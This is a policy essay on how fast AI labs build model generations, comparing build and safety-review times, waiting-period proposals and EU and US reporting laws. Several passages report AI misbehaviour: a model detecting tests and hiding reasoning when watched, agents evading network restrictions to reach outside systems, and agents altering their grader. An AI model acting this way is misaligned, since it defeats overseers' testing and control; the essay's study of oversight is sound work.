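The most dramatic figures come from Anthropic, which reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more lines of code do not mean proportionately more useful work. It also thinks the true gain among the staff polled was somewhat less than fourfold.

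Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, which is harder to automate than coding. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a person had sent an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the answers. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that the models are improving at a part of research that still slows the cycle down. It does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

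None of these figures translates directly into a faster cycle. Suppose a lab takes 180 days to produce a generation, with 60 days of staff work and 120 days of waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI lets the staff work four times as fast, their 60 days shrink to 15 and the cycle to 135. The cycle is then only a quarter shorter, and if each generation brings the same gain in capability, the pace of gains rises by a third.

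Using the same invented numbers, each generation's gain would also have to grow by half to double the pace, as METR's researchers found at Anthropic. Outsiders could do this calculation properly if they had the real dates.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with Argon in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to the iXBT article, Google drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists and on an internal index that combines 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, almost 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment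 and computing power.

The finding of "no significant acceleration" is stronger evidence against a very large acceleration than against a moderate one. The faster period lasted only about six months, roughly the length of one pretraining cycle. With so little data, a real increase of 30% could easily fail to reach significance, just as the 10% decline in the detection example does after five cycles.

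The index also combines the length of a development cycle with the gain made in it. If Google's cycle had been six months, 0.091 points a month would have amounted to about 0.55 points per generation. Google could then have reached the faster rate by making the same gain every 4.6 months, or by gaining 0.71 points every six months. Google presumably knows which is closer to the truth, and reporting a few dates would let others find out.

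Google's figures on code show why the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to the speed of research. AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. One complicated code migration took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier. Yet over the same period Google could detect no acceleration in its research as a whole. One reason is that people still had to work on about 88% of code changes, even after the proportion handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People also still chose research directions, planned experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

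These percentages are hard to compare with Anthropic's because Google's 11.9% counts changes to code, while Anthropic's 26% counts research and development work of all kinds. Generation times could be more comparable because both companies would measure them in days, as long as they used the same start and end events.

By late November Google's message had changed. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that self-improvement was partly responsible for the faster pace, though Mint reports that he also cited Google's research investment, computing infrastructure and custom chips as advantages. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview did not reveal how large the effect of self-improvement was or describe the full training process. He and the October report may both be right, since Google had finished three more models in the meantime.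 Dates would provide a test, because if Argon made a large difference to later work, post-training cycles after Argon should be shorter than those before it or bring larger gains for the same amount of computing.

In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it expanded its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks requires more transparency. Mowshowitz still found Google's 217-page document frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. A short table of dates might do more than extra pages to show how fast a lab is moving.

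### Which figures to read together

Generation times are most informative alongside the gain per generation on fixed tests, the chips and computing power used for each run, and the share of research that AI does.

| Generation time | Gain per generation | Chips and computing per model | AI's share of research | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Rises | AI is shortening the cycle |
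| Falls | Steady | More chips, same computing | Steady | The lab has bought speed |
| Falls | Falls in proportion | Less computing | Steady | Smaller models, with no change in pace |
| Steady | Rises | Steady | Rises | AI is making each generation better, not quicker |
| Steady or rises | Steady | Steady | Rises | Human review, a shortage of chips for experiments or a deliberate pause is holding the lab back |

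A rule limited to generation times would miss the fourth pattern. A government that could collect only one figure would learn more about pace from dated test scores. But it could not use scores alone to distinguish quicker cycles from larger gains, and Ord's argument about large jumps gives a reason to care about the difference.

The division of computing power is probably a better measure of the share of research that AI does than the amount of code. Chan and colleagues consider it fairly easy for a company to report, and recommend it for confidential reports to governments. It comes from records of how the chips were used, so it depends less on what staff think of their own productivity. It is still imperfect, because a lab might give its staff more AI simply because it has more chips.

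Several causes will often affect training time at once, and the reported figures can separate their effects only roughly. Suppose a lab cuts its pretraining run from 100 days to 40 while using twice as many chips and the same total computing. Doubling the chips could shorten the run to 50 days at best. The other ten days must come from getting more out of each chip, through fewer crashes or faster training code. If the lab's records showed that AI systems had found most of these improvements, the ten-day reduction would be direct evidence that its models were shortening their own development cycle.

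## Comparing the time to build a model with the time to check it

If a lab finishes a new model every 60 days and a thorough safety review takes 90, reviewers will fall behind even if AI never improves any faster than it does today. This second argument for reporting build times therefore does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started from the same worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called on labs to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

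### Two published times

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each lab to publish both the build time already described and the "time to check" for every new generation of model. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. Someone independent of the lab must define the review before it starts. The review has to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. Medical researchers similarly state before a trial what result will count as success.

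The name is deliberate because a review with a fixed scope ends, while the effort to understand why a model behaves as it does may never end.

Each lab would also publish, in advance, a rule for what it must finish before the next important step, such as training a successor or releasing the model. The lab might have to run particular tests, review any serious incident, and resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty. Comparing the two times shows whether checking is under pressure, and the rule determines when that pressure requires the lab to pause.

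A lab could publish all this on its own. For binding pauses, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect once enough labs have signed, and eventually a law, because if only one lab bound itself to pause, its rivals would carry on. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in more of it.

### Review debt

Rosenbacke and colleagues worry most about "review debt", which a lab accumulates when it trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the uncertainties, incidents and new abilities identified in the last one.

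Suppose a lab finishes its first model on day 0 and another every 60 days, and a single team reviews them in order, taking 90 days for each. The fifth model is ready on day 240 but has to queue, so its review ends on day 450. By then the model is 210 days old and the lab has built three newer ones. A second team would stop the queue from growing, but each review would still end 30 days after the next model was ready.

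A lab can review a model quickly and still have review debt. It could finish the review in 20 days, discover that the model sometimes conceals what it is doing, and train the successor without finding out why. Its published times would look excellent. Another lab might take 200 days to review a model that it built in 100 and have no review debt, because it waits for the answers before training the next model.

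Rosenbacke and colleagues deny that any ratio of checking time to build time marks the boundary of safety. They see no reason why an adequate review must take less time than training, or why humans should lose control when the two times are equal. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to checking. If a lab buys more chips and cuts a build from 100 days to 50, the ratio doubles even if the model and the review stay the same. A widening gap is a reason to ask which findings the lab has left unresolved, because those findings matter more than the gap.

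### How long checks have taken

The evidence on checking times comes mostly from press reports and company statements. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

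Events since then do not show a steady decline. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is otherwise very critical of the company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before giving the model to a limited group of users. These periods are hard to compare with each other or with the 2025 figures, because one is a release delay, the other is a pause in training, and neither shows how long an independent team worked on a defined review. They do show that labs sometimes make time when they are worried enough.

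More time for testing does not guarantee that testers will learn whether a model is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under the two-number proposal, that inconclusive result could have counted as a completed review. OpenAI could still have released the model if its rule let it formally accept the uncertainty, but it would have had to put its acceptance on record.

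An incident at OpenAI in 2026 gives a rough idea of how long it can take to understand a warning sign. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around restrictions on their network access and reached another company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this lag of about two months as an example of something labs should record, not as a typical checking time. The lag might have been shorter if someone had set out in May to complete a defined review. Still, a lab on a 60-day cycle could have finished a new generation of models in that time.

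After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own past tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If the reported checking time stopped when the review ended, it would leave out discoveries like these. A fuller record would include the date of any problem found later that the review should have caught.

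### A pause needs a starting date

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law requiring time to check new models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, quotes the key passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A lab that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Safety work would be exempt (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

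Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the 14 days start when training ends for each model that "advances the frontier".

Both versions need a date that separates one generation from the next, and the choice of date makes a big difference. For example, the invented lab described earlier used Model 1 from 14 July to 28 August to help make Model 2. The table gives three possible starting dates for a 60-day wait.

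| The wait starts when the lab | The wait ends | Effect on Model 1's help with Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| finishes the base model, 30 May | 29 July | Help starts 15 days late |
| finishes Model 1, 14 July | 12 September | No help unless the lab delays Model 2 |
| releases Model 1, 13 August | 12 October | No help unless the lab delays Model 2 |

If a lab could choose the starting date, it might count from the base model and lose only 15 days of Model 1's help, even though most of the abilities that worry a regulator might not appear until post-training.

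annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a way to fix the date. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a set number of days after that filing, perhaps ten at first and up to 90 later, the lab may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. It may go on training the same weights. The rule covers a whole model family as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

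annawang considered a stricter rule that would also block training of the next checkpoint, but decided against it. Developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would pile up unused while training stood still. The hash settles when a wait starts, but someone still has to judge whether a model is "substantially more capable". The gain per generation would therefore matter to this rule as much as the dates.

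The date matters even more under some proposals. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions of a deployment lag. Under the first, a lab may use only models that are at least a set number of months old for AI research. Under the second, it may use only models no more capable than those it had already trained that many months ago. A regulator would need a dated history of the lab's models to apply either version.

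Outsiders have no such history for Anthropic's other recent delay. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This is close to the kind of rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, since the next step depends on finishing earlier work. But as Tech Trenches points out, no outsider saw the original November date, none will see pretraining start, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic's October filing to investors did mention a delay of more than a month, so the company probably did postpone something. A dated report filed before the change would have shown for certain whether it did.

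### What a wait does to a 60-day and a 165-day cycle

Suppose one lab takes 60 days to make each generation with the help of the one before, and another takes 165 days, the time the invented lab needed from the start of training to the release of Model 1. If both labs stop all capability research during a 60-day wait, the wait adds 60 days to each lab's cycle. Provided that the gain per generation stays the same, the first lab's pace halves as its cycle grows to 120 days, while the second lab's pace falls by only 27% as its cycle grows to 225 days. The same wait slows the faster lab much more, which suits a rule meant to prevent runaway acceleration.

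In practice, a lab would keep working with its previous model while it waits to use the new one. Suppose the new model does the research 20% faster. In a 60-day wait, the old model does as much work as the new one would in 50 days, so the wait sets the lab back only ten days.

| Normal cycle | Wait | Cycle if research stops | Cycle if the previous model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 14 days | 74 days | about 62 days |
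| 60 days | 60 days | 120 days | 70 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 150 days | 72 days |
| 165 days | 14 days | 179 days | about 167 days |
| 165 days | 60 days | 225 days | 175 days |
| 165 days | 90 days | 255 days | 180 days |

In the third row, the old model completes all the work in 72 days, so the lab finishes the next generation before it is allowed to use the current one. The lab can still build models during the wait, but a new model can't help build its immediate successor.

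A wait delays a lab more when the new model is a larger advance on the last. If the new model made research twice as fast instead of 20% faster, a 60-day wait would set either lab back 30 days instead of ten.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a similar comparison in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They too say the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. His estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies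 to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a lab that improved its models in many small steps might avoid some of the waits.

Amodei describes Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay as very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, since a delay can shrink a company's lead but hardly slow AI progress if research continues in the meantime. A later start date for one training run therefore gives a regulator only weak evidence that the development cycle has slowed.

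A strict wait would also set a minimum length for the loop in which a new model helps build the next, an effect these estimates do not capture. Under Li and colleagues' proof, that minimum would rule out singular growth if it applied to every improvement, but Amodei's threshold would let smaller improvements skip the wait.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI by capping the share of computing power that labs spend on making it more capable, which requires no boundary between generations. In its example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. elifland and romeo rate such a cap as equal to a deployment lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap avoids disputes about when a model was finished, but the lab and its auditors must decide which work improves capabilities and which improves safety. A waiting period that exempts safety work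 raises the same question. A government that chose only a cap would have less need for generation times, but could still use them to check whether the cap was slowing the cycle.

### Why a checking time can mislead

The time to check a model is harder to interpret than the time to build it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. A team may spend weeks waiting for access, or run the same weak test a thousand times. The proposal also assumes reviewers can see everything. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that they have fully delivered it. Reviewers who could see only half the relevant material might finish sooner, and the published figure would look better because they had checked less.

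Checking may not fall behind building, because labs can automate it too. If AI can shorten the building of a model, it can probably shorten some of the checking. OpenAI gave automation as one reason for its shorter evaluations in 2025, and software can search far more transcripts than people could read. Shorter checking times might therefore be a good sign. But automated checks can fail in ways that a duration would not reveal. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and the agents in the OpenAI incident altered the program that graded them. The exemption for safety work would even let a lab use a new model to help write the tests that model must pass. To tell whether checking took less time because tools improved or because work was skipped, a regulator would need to know what the review covered, how much of it people did and which questions it left open.

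Publishing build and checking times could make reviews worse. If investors and customers compared checking times, they might take a long review as a sign of a troubled model or a slow team, and managers might press reviewers to finish. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect labs to game both numbers as soon as they matter. They propose that an outside supervisor keep the records and that the lab not be allowed to set a deadline for the review. Publication could also push labs toward longer reviews, because a lab that reported spending 165 days building a model and four days reviewing it would invite awkward questions. Labs can now avoid such questions by publishing nothing.

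If a lab may take its next step as soon as reviewers finish, it has a financial incentive to hurry them. A fixed wait of, say, 60 days removes that incentive, because nobody gains by finishing on day 20, but it also lets the lab proceed on day 61 even if the reviewers have found something they cannot explain. A rule could require both a minimum wait and a completed review. Reviewers would then have no reason to hurry during the first 60 days, though the pressure would return if the review ran longer.

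## What existing and proposed laws already require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to record how many days they spent training a model and to give a European regulator that figure on request. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that withhold it. No American law in force requires this, although California requires developers to publish release dates and the dates when they first used their training data.

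| Rule | Time or date | Who receives it | When | Which models | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Length of training | The Commission's AI Office | On request | General-purpose models on the EU market, except some open ones | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Release date | The public | By release | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Civil penalty |
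| California AB 2013 (in force) | Dates when the developer first used its datasets | The public | Before each release | Most generative AI offered to Californians | No penalty in the text |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Release date | The public | By release | Frontier models, defined much as in SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | None | Federal agencies get access to the model | Up to 30 days before other partners | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | None, because it is voluntary |
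| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Dates of safety incidents | Commerce Department | Within 72 hours | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (proposal) | None, but figures on automated research | A federal regulator | Every quarter | All research at the largest developers | Penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records |

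### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the EU market to keep the technical documentation listed in its Annex XI. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this includes the computing resources used to train the model, the training time and other relevant details. The annex does not define training time, so it could mean only the main pretraining run or everything up to release.

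The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a standard form for this documentation. The code is voluntary, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. How much the form reveals about training time depends on who is asking:

- The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can get the figure in calendar days and in "hardware days", each to at least one significant figure. A hardware day is one chip working for one day.
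- National regulators can get only a range: less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, or more than six.
- Companies that build products on the model have no right to the figure, and neither does the public. The Commission merely encourages labs to consider publishing what they document.

With hardware days as well as calendar days, the AI Office could check whether a run was shorter simply because the lab used more chips. The form's examples are 90 calendar days, 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 days on the newer H100s. If all three figures described one run, the lab would have used an average of about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s.

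But one significant figure is too coarse to show a gradual change. Suppose each of a lab's runs is 10% shorter than the last, and they take 120, 108, 97, 87, 79 and 71 days. The rounded figures are 100, 100, 100, 90, 80 and 70, so the first two reductions disappear. National regulators would see a single change, from the three-to-six-month range to the one-to-three-month range. Labs may give more exact figures but don't have to.

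A bigger weakness is that each lab decides what period to measure. For Model 1, the invented lab could report 90 days of pretraining, 45 days of post-training, or 135 days for both. It would have to state which period it had chosen, but if another lab chose differently, the AI Office could not compare the two figures. The form also leaves out the dates when training started and ended, so even a complete set of forms would not show how far apart a lab's runs were. If the AI Office knew only that pretraining took 90 days and that the lab released Model 1 on 13 August, it could conclude only that the run began by mid-May.

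Some of the form's other entries help, including the release date, the date when the model reached the EU market, and the training compute to two significant figures. The lab must also name any earlier model that the new one modifies, but only if the earlier model was on the market. The invented lab made Model 2 from an unreleased base, not from Model 1, so it could arguably write "N/A" and leave the AI Office unaware that the two models shared a base. One form can also cover several versions of a model, which could merge several rounds of post-training into one entry.

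Companies must have the paperwork ready when a model goes on the market, so a lab that cancels a model before release, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Pro, would normally not need to fill out the form. For released models, companies must update the form when something relevant changes and keep old versions for ten years. The AI Office could therefore assemble a history of training times later, even if it did not ask for each figure at the time.

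When the AI Office requests information, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for what it strictly needs for its tasks under the Act. National regulators have to request information through the AI Office, and everyone who receives it must keep it confidential. An official who wanted training times purely to forecast AI progress might struggle to justify the request. Asking for training times would be easier to justify for models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra safety duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

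The duty to keep documentation began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 by demanding documents, obtaining access to models for testing, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No fine over training times had become public by early December 2026. Companies' answers are confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether the AI Office has asked for training times.

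Older models are another gap. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) notes that models already on the EU market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 before that 2025 date. Their training times would help show how long the company's development cycles took before its recent burst of progress, but the AI Office may have to wait until August 2027 to get them.

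### California

California has two relevant laws, and both produce public documents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must give the release date, but it doesn't have to give any dates from training. Release dates are public anyway, so requiring them adds little. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, which leaves much of that decision to them.

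A duty to report on internal use is more promising. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and the office keeps them confidential. A summary might reveal that staff had begun to use a new model, but the law does not require developers to report the start date. A lab on a 60-day cycle could finish one model and get halfway through the next between quarterly filings.

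SB 53's transparency reports also cover only frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. If his figures count training the way the law does, SB 53 didn't require transparency reports for those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. A regulator who added training dates to the required reports would then get dates for only part of Anthropic's sequence of models.

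Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation from a large developer.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later policies. It lists the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research among the challenges California still has to address.

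The other law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), comes closer to covering training times, though it was meant to tell consumers what data a generative AI system had learned from. It requires developers to post a summary of their datasets before each release or substantial modification. The summary must include the dates when they first used the datasets during development. The law sets no minimum amount of computing, so it covers small models too. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those made only for federal agencies for defence purposes.

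These dates could reveal when training began. If the invented lab listed its pretraining text and post-training tasks separately, it would have to give dates of about 1 March and 30 May for Model 1. When it later released a model built on its next base, readers could see that pretraining of that base had started on about 1 August, 153 days after pretraining started for Model 1.

In practice the dates may be less informative. A lab usually tries its data on small models first. If the invented lab had started doing so on 10 January, its date of first use would be seven weeks before the main run. That date would help someone measure the whole cycle, but would mislead anyone who took it for the start of pretraining. Large labs also use many datasets, and the law requires only a "high-level" summary of them. Parker, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1,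 2026*, points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" or provide a way to enforce compliance.

Earlier versions of the bill would have revealed more about training time. In April 2024 it required the dates when a developer "first and last used" each dataset, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). By June it required only a summary covering all the datasets, but still included the dates of last use, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). Before the governor signed the bill in September, the Legislature dropped those dates, which would often have let readers estimate how long each stage of training took.

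The Assembly committee's analysis shows how little information lawmakers had about training times. To explain why a developer can't easily remove data from a finished model, it estimated that GPT-4 had taken four to seven months to train, citing a post on LessWrong.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act now resembles SB 53 in many respects and requires the same kind of transparency report, including the model's release date (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the extra duties for large developers now depend on revenue instead of computing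 power.

The biggest difference for training times is that New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a separate disclosure statement. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The office is a new one in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it can also write rules. The wording may let it demand training dates without new legislation, although a developer could argue that this exceeded the law's purpose.

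However, developers renew the statement only every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or after a material change. A lab with a 165-day cycle could complete four generations in two years. Unless the office treated each new training run as a material change, it would learn about most runs long after they had ended. According to BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

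### Federal orders

The United States has come closest to a national reporting duty with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training of powerful models, the security measures protecting that training, who held the finished weights, and the results of safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to supply required information.

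In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the executive order's reporting requirement quarterly. Companies would have had to report any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned to start within six months, and then answer the bureau's questions. Neither the order nor the proposed rule listed training time, but the bureau could have asked about it. SB 53 and the European form do not require companies to notify a government before a run begins, as the rule would have.

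The notices alone would have been too imprecise to measure cycles. If a run was planned in one quarter, under way in the next and finished by the one after, a regulator would have had to ask for the dates to learn whether it had lasted 60 days or 120. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, creates no reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Officials therefore use a classified process to test models' cyber capabilities and decide which ones the order covers. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily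 give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It also rules out using the section on voluntary access to create a mandatory licence.

The government may learn of a model through this process before the public does. It might see the model during development, because developers can ask for an early decision on whether the order covers it. But the order doesn't require developers to reveal when training started or ended, or when their staff began to use the model.

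The process may also have made release dates a less reliable measure of how fast labs work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint for federal AI law, says the administration regularly blocks frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, part of the time between two releases may be spent waiting for officials.

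### Bills and proposals in Washington

In early June 2026, members of Congress circulated a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft released that week that would create a federal system for governing AI and temporarily override some state laws. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report serious incidents. Its thresholds depended only on revenue, so a well-funded lab with no revenue could have trained frontier models without reporting anything.

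On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would close that loophole by covering any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. These developers would have to publish transparency reports and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need a published safety framework, an annual independent audit and an entry in a public register. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

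None of these main duties requires a lab to report training times. An incident report would have to include the date of the incident, but it would appear only after something had gone wrong. The bill does start a developer's obligations as soon as its training passes the computing threshold, so the lab would have to record that date. A run that ended at 2 × 10^26 operations would pass the threshold roughly halfway through if the lab trained at a steady speed. The date would not show how long the run took, but the rule shows that lawmakers are willing to attach duties to an event during training, not just to a release.

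The FRONTIER Act could make it harder for states to require labs to report training dates. It would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If it passed without a requirement for training dates, California probably could not add one to SB 53. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

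Americans for Responsible Innovation would give states more freedom to regulate. Under its blueprint, complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. A state could therefore still require labs to report training dates if federal law did not.

The blueprint is also the most detailed plan for regular reports on how AI research is changing. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter they would file confidential figures on how automated their research is, above all the share of computing power used for work AI does autonomously. They would also report how much of that work people check. They would have to report any substantial change in automation between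 filings within four business days of discovering it. The group modelled these requirements on the quarterly and urgent reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The filings would cover all of a developer's research, including work on smaller models, which SB 53 misses. They would also cover models that only the lab's staff use. The regulator would publish summaries of the section on safety, testing and oversight, along with combined reports on the industry, but keep the rest confidential. A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but not for errors it corrected in good faith.

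Yet the blueprint does not require labs to report how long training takes, which is surprising given the group's own reasoning. It wants the filings because automated research could outrun the government's regular reviews of safety standards, which work only if AI advances at "a pace the cycles can match". The regulator could not tell from the automation figures alone whether research was outrunning the reviews. It would need to compare the length of its own cycle with the length of the lab's.

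Dates would also meet the group's preference for measures that an auditor can verify. The group treats developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of human work their AI systems have replaced, only as a supplement. An auditor can check a training run's start date against the cluster's records, which is much easier than checking such an estimate.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes the group's framework for giving the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with AI developers. The framework is not a bill, and the group says its support for any law will depend on the exact wording.

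### The missing dates

No current rule produces a dated record of how long each lab's models take to pretrain and post-train, and none of these proposals would. The table shows who would learn each fact about the invented lab's Model 1 under the laws in force.

| Fact | Who would learn it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining began on 1 March | The public, if the lab gave a separate date for its pretraining data and had not used it in earlier experiments |
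| Pretraining took 90 days | The AI Office, if it asked and the lab had measured that period |
| Pretraining ended on 30 May | Nobody directly |
| Post-training began on 30 May | The public, if the lab gave a separate date for its post-training data |
| Post-training ended on 14 July | Nobody directly |
| Staff began to use the model on 14 July | Nobody for certain, though a summary sent to California might suggest it |
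| The lab released the model on 13 August | The public |

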